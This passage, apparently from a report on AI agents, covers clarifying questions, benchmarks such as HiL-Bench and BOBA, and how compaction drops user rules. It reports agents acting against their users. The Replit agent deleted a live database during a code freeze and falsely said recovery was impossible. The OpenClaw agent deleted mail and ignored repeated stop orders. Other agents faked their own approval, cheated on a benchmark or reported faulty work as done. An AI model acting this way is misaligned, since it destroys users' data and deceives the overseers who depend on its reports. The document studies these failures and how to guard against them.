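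In some cells, agents did better with a late answer than with full instructions from the start. On the SWE-Bench Pro context variants, they solved 92% when the answer came at the 90% mark and 67% with full instructions, a difference of about three combinations out of 12. The researchers attribute such results to chance, and suggest that a short separate message may also stand out more than the same words inside a long request. The columns for full instructions and no answer can also include up to four combinations that the timed columns leave out.

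The four models' results tended to rise and fall on the same variants, which Gulati and colleagues take as evidence that timing effects depend on the task rather than the model. But the agreement was strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made almost no difference, so it may show little more than that the same tasks were hard for every model.

### Wasted actions

A late answer can also waste time even when the agent eventually succeeds. The researchers counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before the answer arrived but did not take it in the runs with full instructions.

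| Benchmark | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, share of earlier actions | 0% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| MCP-Atlas, share of earlier actions | 38% | 40% | 49% | 53% | 53% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, number of actions | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

The number of wasted actions grows faster than the percentages do, because each later percentage applies to more actions. In a 40-action office task, the average rates would mean about 3 wasted actions out of 20 at the midpoint and about 8 out of 36 at 90%. The percentages also overstate the waste, because they include exploration that taught the agent something useful, such as listing the tables in a database.

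The figure for MCP-Atlas at 10% is high because its tasks are short, at 6 to 20 actions. At that point most agents had taken only one action, and in 38% of cases it was one they didn't take when they had full instructions. If C were also 38%, the bound would limit the gain from a goal answer to 40 × 0.62, or about 25 points, but the measured gain was 38 points. The comparison is rough because the waste figures combine all kinds of missing information, but it suggests that the bound overstates how much early mistakes reduce the gain. An agent that opens the wrong folder, for example, can open the right one next.

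### When agents asked by themselves

In a separate set of 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked one question in each of 23 sessions, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Of all first questions, 72% came between 25% and 50% of the way through the run.

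The instructions in these sessions, which Gulati and colleagues call unscripted, encouraged questions with much the same warning as in the tests by Pu and colleagues. Agents without that warning might ask less often or later. Newer models still seldom ask questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), users left out the most in information tasks. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and every other model in 5% or fewer.

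The PwC team concludes that no model asks at the best time. For questions about goals, the team based that best time mainly on results from MCP-Atlas, but it observed the models' questions in TheAgentCompany, where clarifying the goal 10% of the way through a run brought no benefit. The sessions do show that agents tend to ask only after a good deal of work, but not how much the delay reduced their success.

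### What other timing experiments found

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the PwC experiment. In the closest comparison, the slightly older *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 tasks on imitation websites and had a simulated user add, correct or withdraw a detail partway through. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of tasks without the update. With it, the agent succeeded on 47% when the update came after 20% of the run, 56% at 40%, 55% at 60% and 57% at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 13% without the update, 47% with an early one and 42% with a late one.

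These results resemble those from SWE-Bench Pro more than MCP-Atlas. Zou and colleagues also report that smaller models do worse with late updates. But their table lists identical figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at the three later times on every website, which looks like a copying error, so the claim needs checking.

In the same experiment, most of the recovery happened within about ten actions of the message. An agent therefore needs some of its budget left when the answer comes, and it has to replace work based on the old assumption. In a failed route-planning run, the agent acknowledged the new starting point but left the old one in the form and reported travel times from the wrong place.

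Late information can reduce accuracy even when an agent has no actions to undo. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting corrections while models were still reasoning about a maths or programming problem. Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when the correction came late. Models often treated the correction as doubtful and kept solving the original problem. Adding a sentence to confirm that the correction came from the user removed the loss on the easier maths problems. These were mostly small models answering single questions, but the finding suggests that a late message should state which earlier instruction it replaces.

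### Where this puts the checkpoint

To clarify the goal, the evidence favours a human checkpoint before the run or within the agent's first few actions, such as a review of its plan. The agent can't be relied on to ask about the goal that early. A late answer is still worth sending on coding tasks, where late answers often helped.

The percentages are harder to apply to an overnight run because they refer to actions, not hours, and no task in the PwC experiment had more than 121 expected actions. In a run of several thousand actions, 10% could mean hundreds of edits. The experiment can't show whether an agent's chance of recovery depends on the share of the run it has completed or on the amount of work it would have to redo.

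An agent that asks early can also keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can ask a person a question and meanwhile do the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. Suppose it has ten hours of such work, and the person has a one-in-ten chance of being available in any hour. An agent that asks at once finishes after 13 or 14 hours on average, while one that does the work first and then asks needs about 20. The agents in the PwC experiment couldn't ask early because nobody had told them that anything was missing.

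When an important answer comes late, restarting the agent may work better than correcting it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends putting all settled requirements into one updated specification and restarting from that, because later corrections tend to leave the structure of the original misunderstanding in place. The PwC figures give a rough idea of what a restart could gain. On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal halfway through succeeded 44% of the time, against 80% for agents that had it from the start. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 67% and 83%. The experiment didn't test restarting, however, and a restart at that point would lose the first half of the run. If the agent has already converted the shop's live invoice records, the developer also has to restore those before she starts again.

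## Whether agents know when to ask a person

In the PwC experiment, the agent received the missing information whether or not it had noticed a gap. With a real user, the agent has to notice the gap, judge that it can't fill it alone, and ask a question precise enough to get the right answer. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this. Like LHAW, it comes from Scale AI and removes information from tasks that agents could already do, but most of its gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work.

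### What the gaps look like

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are changes to software projects from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, a collection of plain-language questions that an agent answers by writing a database query in the language SQL. Trained annotators altered each task so that it contained three to five gaps, 1,131 in all. The gaps are of three kinds:

- missing information (42%): a question asks about "quick pit stops", but nothing states how short a quick stop is
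- ambiguous requests (36%): a question asks about countries in the Middle East, and different users would include different countries
- contradictory information (22%): a request for figures on northern California schools names schools in southern California

The invoice task could easily contain such a gap. The developer's request may look complete until the agent opens the customer database and finds forty invoices marked "disputed". The new billing service doesn't have that status, and only the developer can decide what should happen to those invoices.

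The annotators could use a gap only if an agent could neither guess the answer nor find it in the project. They couldn't leave out the number of times a program should retry a failed request, for example, because an experienced programmer would guess three. Each gap also had exactly one correct answer. Scale AI then checked that reference models succeeded on each task at most 5% of the time when they had nobody to ask, and that at least one model succeeded close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

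A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the person. It compared each question with a hidden list of gaps and returned the answer if the question targeted one of them. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents' instructions told them that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask about anything they couldn't resolve from the environment.

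### How the benchmark scores questions

Question precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap. Gap recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues describe a task with five gaps and an agent that asks 50 questions. Four of the questions address gaps, so recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 80% and precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or about 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%, a high score for an agent that asked 46 unnecessary questions.

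The formula weights precision and recall equally, but a user may care more about one than the other. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent resolves all four with eight questions, and another resolves two with two questions. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, but only the first can complete the task. The developer would surely rather answer four unnecessary questions than get a wrong set of invoices, at least while she is available to answer.

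Ask-F1 also does not determine how many tasks an agent solves. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, both solved about 20% of all tasks, but their Ask-F1 scores were 43% and 30%.

### How far success fell

Trinh and colleagues ran four models in the same harness, SWE-Agent. The success rates are again pass@3.

| Model | Full information | Can ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
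|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
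| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask a person, its success rate fell from 90.7% to 39.3% on the database tasks and from 69.1% to 9.4% on the software tasks. It still had the highest success rate of the four models on both. The paper's body text instead gives the best scores as 38% and 12%, and those figures are also quoted elsewhere.

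The fall is so steep partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. On the database tasks, Opus resolved 61% of the gaps, and each task had about four. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, close to the measured 39%. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, but the measured figure was 17%, so its useful questions were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

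The simulated person also made asking harder than it should be. In a check against human judgements, it recognised only 91% of the valid questions. An agent that asked four valid questions therefore had about a 69% chance of getting all four answers at the first try, although it could rephrase a rejected question. If a question covered two gaps, the simulated person answered at most one part, whereas a real colleague would answer both.

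### Whether the tasks exaggerate the cost of not asking

A developer can't use these drops in success to predict how often her own agent will fail, because Scale AI discarded every task that agents could pass without asking. LHAW didn't discard such tasks, and agents with nobody to ask still solved most of its coding tasks. Many everyday gaps in instructions have an obvious default or an answer somewhere in the code.

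Real users also accept more than one answer. Someone who wants figures for the Middle East may be happy with any sensible list of countries if the agent states which ones it counted, but in HiL-Bench only one list is correct.

This objection applies less to recall, because recall measures how agents behave at gaps where guessing doesn't work, which are the gaps where asking matters. Suppose one in ten of the shop's requests contains one such gap. An agent that misses 39% of them, as Opus did on the database tasks, would get about four requests in a hundred wrong as a result. At Opus's recall on the software tasks, it would get six or seven wrong. That is a much smaller effect than a fall from 69% to 9%, but the developer wouldn't know which requests were wrong.

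The one-in-ten figure is invented, since HiL-Bench doesn't measure how common such gaps are. Trinh and colleagues call confident, unannounced mistakes a key cause of a failure rate above 90% in companies' trials of agents. They cite *CRMArena-Pro* for that rate, but it is a benchmark of business tasks, so it can't show why real trials fail.

The benchmark's simulated person, like the one in LHAW, is always available and has every answer, which probably makes agents look better than they would be in daily use.

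### Gaps that appear only once work has begun

In the timing experiments, settling the goal worked best before the run or very early in it. Trinh and colleagues tested how many gaps an agent can spot that early by giving Opus 4.6 the database tasks with the option to ask but no tools. It couldn't look at the structure of the database, read the company's definitions or run a query. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. In a task with four gaps, it would resolve about one gap in every two runs, instead of two or three in each. Recall fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself.

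A developer who asks "Any questions?" before the agent has opened any files should therefore expect few useful ones. But the agent can inspect a database, read its documentation and ask questions before it changes anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, it could raise the disputed invoices while the developer is still in the office.

Trinh and colleagues didn't test that middle course, in which an agent reads everything, then asks all its questions before starting work. Their figures therefore don't show how many of the gaps an agent would find by reading alone. They also tested only one model on one kind of task, and the annotators had chosen the gaps because they weren't apparent from the request.

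Some gaps will remain even after careful reading. The new billing service might reject invoices above a certain size, and the agent might learn this only when it uploads one at midnight. The developer can't address that limit at six o'clock because neither she nor the agent knows about it, but she can decide in advance how the agent should handle surprises. She might let it choose and record its choice when a decision is easy to reverse, and otherwise have it set the invoice aside and carry on with the others.

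### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what had gone wrong. The model mostly sorted them the same way a second time, but consistent results can still be wrong, and the researchers checked accuracy only by reviewing samples.

The two GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. They asked fewer than two questions per task, and having someone to ask hardly changed the kinds of mistakes they made. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. In another, it was told in its background material that a database column did not exist, but it used the column in a query anyway.

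Opus 4.6 was better at noticing trouble than at acting on it. It used two to five times as many tokens as the other models and often explored at length without running the decisive query. In an "alignment failure", an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. In 9 of Opus's 20 alignment failures (45%) on database runs where it had nobody to ask, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. When it did have someone to ask, the figure was 8 out of 20. Both samples are tiny, but they give no sign that the option to ask fixed the problem.

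Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on the database tasks, 6.6 per task, but only 36% of them addressed a gap. Many were too broad. An instruction to ask more often might help a GPT model, but it would probably just lead Gemini to ask a larger number of vague questions.

Trinh and colleagues regard these patterns as stable traits of each model family. Their software results fit that view less well, because the models failed in much the same ways on those tasks. Opus asked about as many questions per software task as per database task, but its precision was half as high on software tasks. The researchers suggest that software work relies more on general practice, so models fall back on familiar solutions without noticing that something is missing. That would explain why Opus and Gemini had lower recall on software tasks, but both GPT models had slightly higher recall there.

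### Training a model to ask

The researchers then tried to train better judgement into Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba that is small by current standards. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Each question that targeted a gap added 0.3 points to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of the run, the model also received points equal to the share of gaps it had found, so finding two of four added 0.5.

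This reward strongly encourages asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that hits a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. The reward gives no points for solving the task, so any rise in success had to come from better questions.

They trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. The paper's text describes the gains without giving the scores, which appear in a chart in the copy of the paper on Scale AI's site. That copy lists the lead authors in the other order, as Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues.

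| Test tasks and measure | Before training | Trained on the other kind | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Database, pass@3 | 11% | not given | 24% |
| Software, Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Software, pass@3 | 1% | not given | 7% |

The gains in Ask-F1 are large for so little training. The gains in success rate are harder to judge because there were only 30 tasks, so 13 percentage points is about four tasks and six points is about two.

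More interestingly, a model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it couldn't resolve by itself. But both sets of tasks follow the same rules, use the same simulated person and contain at least three gaps per task, so the model may partly have learned that there is always something to ask about in this setting.

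A test that includes complete instructions can separate these explanations. *CLEAT* (2026), a later method for training agents to clarify requests, was tested on both vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on 84% of all instructions. Some rival methods asked about as often on the vague instructions but made worse decisions overall, presumably because they also asked about instructions that were already clear.

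The reward in HiL-Bench also assumes a person with unlimited patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead trains assistants with simulated users who will answer only a limited number of questions, without telling the assistant the limit. It then tests them with real people who write their own requests and stop when they like. This is closer to the situation of an agent whose developer is available for only part of the day.

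### Scores of newer models

Newer models solve more HiL-Bench tasks, but the gains vary widely. In an updated table in the paper by Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Its recall on those tasks was 55%, twice that of GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 improved less, solving 27% of all tasks compared with 24% for Opus 4.6, and its Ask-F1 was slightly lower.

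On the leaderboard of Scale Labs, the company's research arm, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 was first by late October 2026 with 79.7%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.3%. If these scores are pass@3 over both kinds of task, as earlier ones on the leaderboard were, Muse Wonder now does about as well when it has to ask as Opus 4.6 did with full information (79.9% on average).

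The top two places call for caution. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta owns 49% of Scale AI in non-voting shares. Scale AI has also published 200 of the 300 tasks, so any developer could have trained on them. Muse Wonder's score corresponds to 239 of the 300 tasks, which suggests that it includes the public ones. Neither fact shows that anyone trained on the tasks, and Meta's ties with Scale AI are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because GPT-6 Astra, from a different company, also scored high.

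The scores don't show whether these models ask better questions or just more of them. The agents were also told that a person was available and that they should ask that person. On PersonaCUABench, which uses different tasks, GPT-6 Astra seldom asked, even when users had left out the most information.

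## Instructions that were given but did not hold

In HiL-Bench, agents failed because nobody had told them something they needed to know. An agent can also break a rule that its user stated plainly. In July 2025, one agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. In February 2026, another deleted email that its user had asked it only to review.

### The Replit database

Replit is an online service where people build and run software, largely by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using the agent to work on a web app for a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the app and its database were both on Replit.

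The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without his permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which no changes are allowed. SFist (2025) quotes another directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". These were all instructions to the agent, which still had access to the live database.

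Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces Lemkin's July 18 post about the deletion. He wrote that the agent had constantly ignored code freezes, that they had still got good work done the day before, and that it had then deleted the database. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin discovered the loss himself and confronted the agent in the chat, according to Tom's Hardware.

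The agent replied that it had "panicked" and claimed that recovery was impossible, but Replit recovered the data. The Stack points out that the company's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverses everything done since a chosen point, including database changes.

Replit's chief executive apologised for the deletion within days, Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. Geeks Around Globe lists separate databases and safer rollbacks among the company's fixes. With a separate database for development, an agent can make mistakes without affecting the live records.

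It is unclear why the agent deleted the data. Its statement that it panicked is weak evidence, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the text in its context, and Lemkin's question had already accused it of deleting everything without permission during a freeze. Its claim about recovery was false, and Lemkin found lies or half-truths in an apology email he had told it to write. A moment of panic also wouldn't explain why it had ignored earlier freezes. Compaction could have removed the instruction during nine days of work, but Lemkin's account doesn't show whether it did.

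### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had tried the workflow on a test inbox for weeks before using it on her real one.

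Yue asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent could run commands on the Mac, including ones that moved mail to the trash.

Yue noticed the deletions because the agent's messages showed each command as it ran. Her screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to continue looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

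Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox. Yue did not say in her posts whether she recovered the messages. Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore them.

Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. If the test inbox was too small to fill the context window, that would also explain why the problem didn't appear there. But she wasn't sure this was the whole story. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and wrote that she might have missed one. According to CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, no session logs or post-mortem from the developers are public.

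The agent apologised, promised that it wouldn't happen again and saved the approval rule to its memory file. Only the saved rule offers any protection against a repeat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the file's contents survive compaction, whereas Yue had given her rule only in the chat.

In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) began to recognise more phrases as orders to stop, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The Openclaw Newsletter of February 25 lists both this release and the incident. The new phrases match two of Yue's messages, though the release notes don't name her. The change makes a running agent easier to interrupt, but it doesn't keep an approval rule in the agent's context window.

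### How compaction loses a rule

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-enacted Yue's case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They filled an inbox with 460 emails and gave the agent nearly the same instruction. The tool for deleting mail worked without any approval step, so only the agent's obedience protected the inbox. In the runs that went wrong, the rule typically disappeared as follows:

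1. The user states the rule once, at the start of the session.
2. The agent pages through the inbox, and the text of every email enters its context window.
3. At 100,000 tokens, the harness compacts the session.
4. The summary records the task and the progress so far but omits the rule. In one session, it described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions.
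5. The agent now sees only the summary, which gives no sign that a rule is missing.
6. The user writes "Keep going", and the agent starts deleting.

No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In a second set of 100 sessions, the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction.

| State of the rule after compaction | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
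|---|---|---|
| Missing from the summary | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| Kept in the summary | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Restated by the user | 100 | 13 (13%) |

The sample is smaller than it looks because Wang and colleagues made only 20 summaries and continued each with five different phrases. The rule survived in 5 of the 20. The last row also shows that losing the rule isn't the only problem. One agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

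Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, isolated the effect of the missing rule more cleanly. Seven models received a company rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later a request that broke it. They never complied while the rule was in view, but complied in 30% of runs after compaction. One of the models, GLM-5.1, also never broke the rule in a long session without compaction, so the length of the session wasn't to blame. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he put the rule back.

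Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing personal data. "Wait for my approval" belongs with the company policies, because deleting old email would be normal and helpful without that instruction.

### How often rules survive

Chen forced the summaries to be very short and used gpt-oss-120b, which is well behind the best current models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on tasks that last for hours. In one benchmark, the agent must rebuild an existing program and must not copy it, use the internet or base its code on the original. The harness's summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but on average the first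 summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.9.

Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries can't restore it, because the harness writes each summary from the previous one. Some of the rise may also come from the mix of models. The GPT models compacted most often when the harness allowed them little text, and they also lost the most rules, so they probably dominate the later averages. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

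Salle and colleagues found that agents began cheating before the first compaction, with no sign that losing the rules made them start. An agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary, so cheating could even be a cause of the loss.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions from Claude Code, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of the instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the files it has already written, but an instruction like "Don't touch the refund code" may exist only in the conversation.

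Wang and colleagues report a much lower survival rate of 17%, averaged over several summarising methods and three kinds of session. They used mostly small models, and many of their rules were unrelated to the surrounding work. A rule to use metric units, for instance, might appear at the start of a long research session on another subject. But even for 126 constraints that people had written into real requests for software changes, no method kept more than 29%. The 81% from Claude Code is probably the better guide for a developer using a commercial harness, although it covers only one compaction and an overnight run may have many.

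A good task score doesn't show whether an agent still has its rules after compaction, because the agent can finish the work well without them. In the study by Salle and colleagues, the two models with the largest context windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, performed about the same whether the harness compacted early or late.

### Keeping the rule in view

Stronger wording helps rules survive compaction somewhat, but placing them later helps more. In coding and tool-use sessions, Wang and colleagues raised a rule's survival rate from 24% to 38% by introducing it as an important constraint. With the same summariser, a rule survived 36% of the time when it was in the first message and 80% when it was in the last message before compaction. Users normally state their rules at the start, where they are least likely to survive.

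A more reliable method keeps the rules out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting rule to a separate list and attach that list after compaction. The list retained over 90% of the rules. On test questions with two possible answers, agents then chose the rule-following answer at least 93% of the time, up from about 54%.

Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which contains the harness's instructions to the model and is left intact by compaction. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message and by 45 points when the harness had loaded it from memory into the conversation. A memory file therefore protects a rule only if the harness rereads the file after compaction, as Claude Code does with its project file.

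### Stated and enforced rules

All these methods keep an instruction in the model's context, but the model may still disregard it. Lemkin's agent had ignored several freezes. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company shelved the release in September 2026 because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

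An enforced rule, unlike an instruction, uses software outside the model to block the action or limit the damage. The table compares ways to protect a database or an inbox.

| Protection | If the agent loses or ignores the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the chat | Nothing stops the deletion | Compaction may remove it |
| Sentence in a file that the harness rereads | The agent sees the rule again, but can still delete | Depends on obedience |
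| Approval step in the harness | The deletion waits for a person | People may approve out of habit |
| Read-only access | The deletion fails | Also blocks deletions the user wants |
| Separate copy of the data | The agent damages only the copy | Ends when the work moves to the live data |
| Backup | The owner can restore the data | Loses recent work and can't recall sent messages |

The last four protections work regardless of why the agent made the mistake, which is useful when the cause is as uncertain as it was for Lemkin and Yue. Read-only access would have saved Yue's email whether compaction, a leftover instruction or something else caused the deletions. But she wanted the agent to delete mail once she had agreed, so an approval step on the delete command would have suited her better.

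Backups and stop commands help only if the user knows how to use them. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent's claim that recovery was impossible, although Replit's guide described the rollback. Yue had no working way to stop her agent from her phone, and a commenter told her afterwards that OpenClaw already obeyed a plain "stop".

Some rules cannot be enforced technically. In the program-rebuilding benchmark, cutting the network connection would enforce the ban on using the internet, but no permission setting can guarantee that the agent's code is original, so someone has to compare the finished program with the old one.

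For the invoice task, the shop's developer could let the agent convert a copy of the customer database overnight and give it only read access to the live one. She could enforce "Don't touch the refund code" by blocking the agent from writing to the folder that holds it. Permissions can't enforce the requirement that old invoices stay readable, but she can write a test for it and run it herself in the morning, before any live record changes.

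## Twenty coding requests in a row with no outside check

The shop's developer can test one night's work in the morning. But developers also queue up requests that each build on the code the agent wrote for the previous one. Suppose the shop's developer leaves the agent twenty of these for a long weekend: add tax numbers to the invoices, then a search by tax number, then an export of the search results, and so on. If the agent gets the third request wrong and reports it as done, it will build the other seventeen on top of the mistake.

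In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of twenty coding requests and never told them whether their work was right. The agents completed about 95% of requests taken alone, but only 51% of the chains ended with correct code.

### How the requests are made and graded

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of twenty consecutive coding requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta looked for changes that developers had made to a project's code and tests together. They turned a change into a request if the new tests failed before it and passed after it. An agent that completes a chain has therefore redone part of the project's real history.

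A language model, usually a version of Claude Opus, wrote the text of each request. It saw the new tests, related discussions and the developers' notes, but not their code. It was told to describe the behaviour that the tests check, name the functions they call, and never mention the tests. Three models from different companies then compared each text with its tests, and disputed texts were rewritten until all three models accepted them. The typical request is about 500 words long, and the developers' own solution added about 50 lines of code.

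For each request, the agent edits the project, runs any tests it chooses and submits. A separate program then runs the project's original tests and the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. A submission that fails the tests for its own request is a silent miss, because the agent has presented unfinished or faulty work as complete. A test that passed before the submission but now fails is a regression. The agent gets the next request whatever the result.

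Each request starts in a fresh conversation, and only the code carries over, as it does for a developer who opens a new session for every task. The agent doesn't know that the requests form a chain and never learns how it did. A context window that gradually fills up therefore can't explain any decline over the twenty requests.

### Four success rates

Cuadron and Gupta report four rates that are easy to confuse.

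| What counts as a success | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A request taken alone | about 95% | 93–97% |
| A request within a chain | 74% | 66–84% |
| A chain whose final code passes every test | 51% | 39–67% |
| A chain with no failure at any point | 39% | 28–56% |

The range in the first row is for requests that started from the developers' own code.

The second rate understates how well the agents handled each new request, because a request within a chain counts as complete only if the tests that earlier requests left failing now pass too. In 18% of all requests, the agent made no new mistake, but an old one remained. It made a new mistake in about 9%.

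Claude Opus 5.5 did best, leaving correct code at the end of 67% of its chains and making no mistake at any point in 56%. GPT-6 Astra was third, with 53% and 39%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last, with 39% and 28%. These are averages over eight attempts at each chain.

Some chains were much harder than others. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the 280 chains, and all ten failed another 44. On 19 chains, every model failed all eight attempts. When two models both failed a chain, they first went wrong at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. Giving the queue to a second model therefore offers less protection than it would if the models failed independently.

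### How small error rates compound

As long as nothing in a chain has gone wrong, the agents complete the next request about 95.4% of the time, averaged over the ten models. If that rate stays constant, the probability of getting all twenty right is

0.954²⁰ ≈ 0.39

which matches the measured 39%. Cuadron and Gupta did this calculation for each model with its own rate, and every prediction was within three percentage points of the result. The same rate gives 62% for ten requests. To get through 90% of twenty-request chains without a mistake, an agent would have to complete 99.5% of requests.

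This agreement limits what we can conclude from the 39%. The figure depends only on when the first failure happens, so twenty unrelated requests of the same difficulty would give the same result. A chain of requests differs from a set of unrelated ones in what happens after the first failure.

Most mistakes stay in the code. Across the models' first attempts, 12,401 tests failed at some point, and only 27% of them ever passed again. The share ranged from 14% to 33% by model, and most repairs came within one or two requests. Of the 1,697 chains that broke, 360 had recovered completely by the end, which is why more chains end correct than stay correct throughout.

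### Who wrote the code and whether it was right

Later requests might fail because some of the agent's earlier code doesn't work, or because the code works but is hard to build on. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta had eleven models attempt the same later request from two starting points: code the project's developers had written for all the earlier requests, and code the agent had written for them, retrying until every request passed its hidden tests.

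The agents' success rate was on average only one percentage point lower when they built on their own verified code, though three models did clearly worse, by about three or four points. The comparison could include only the stages that an agent had reached with everything correct, so agent code may be a worse base in projects where the agent failed.

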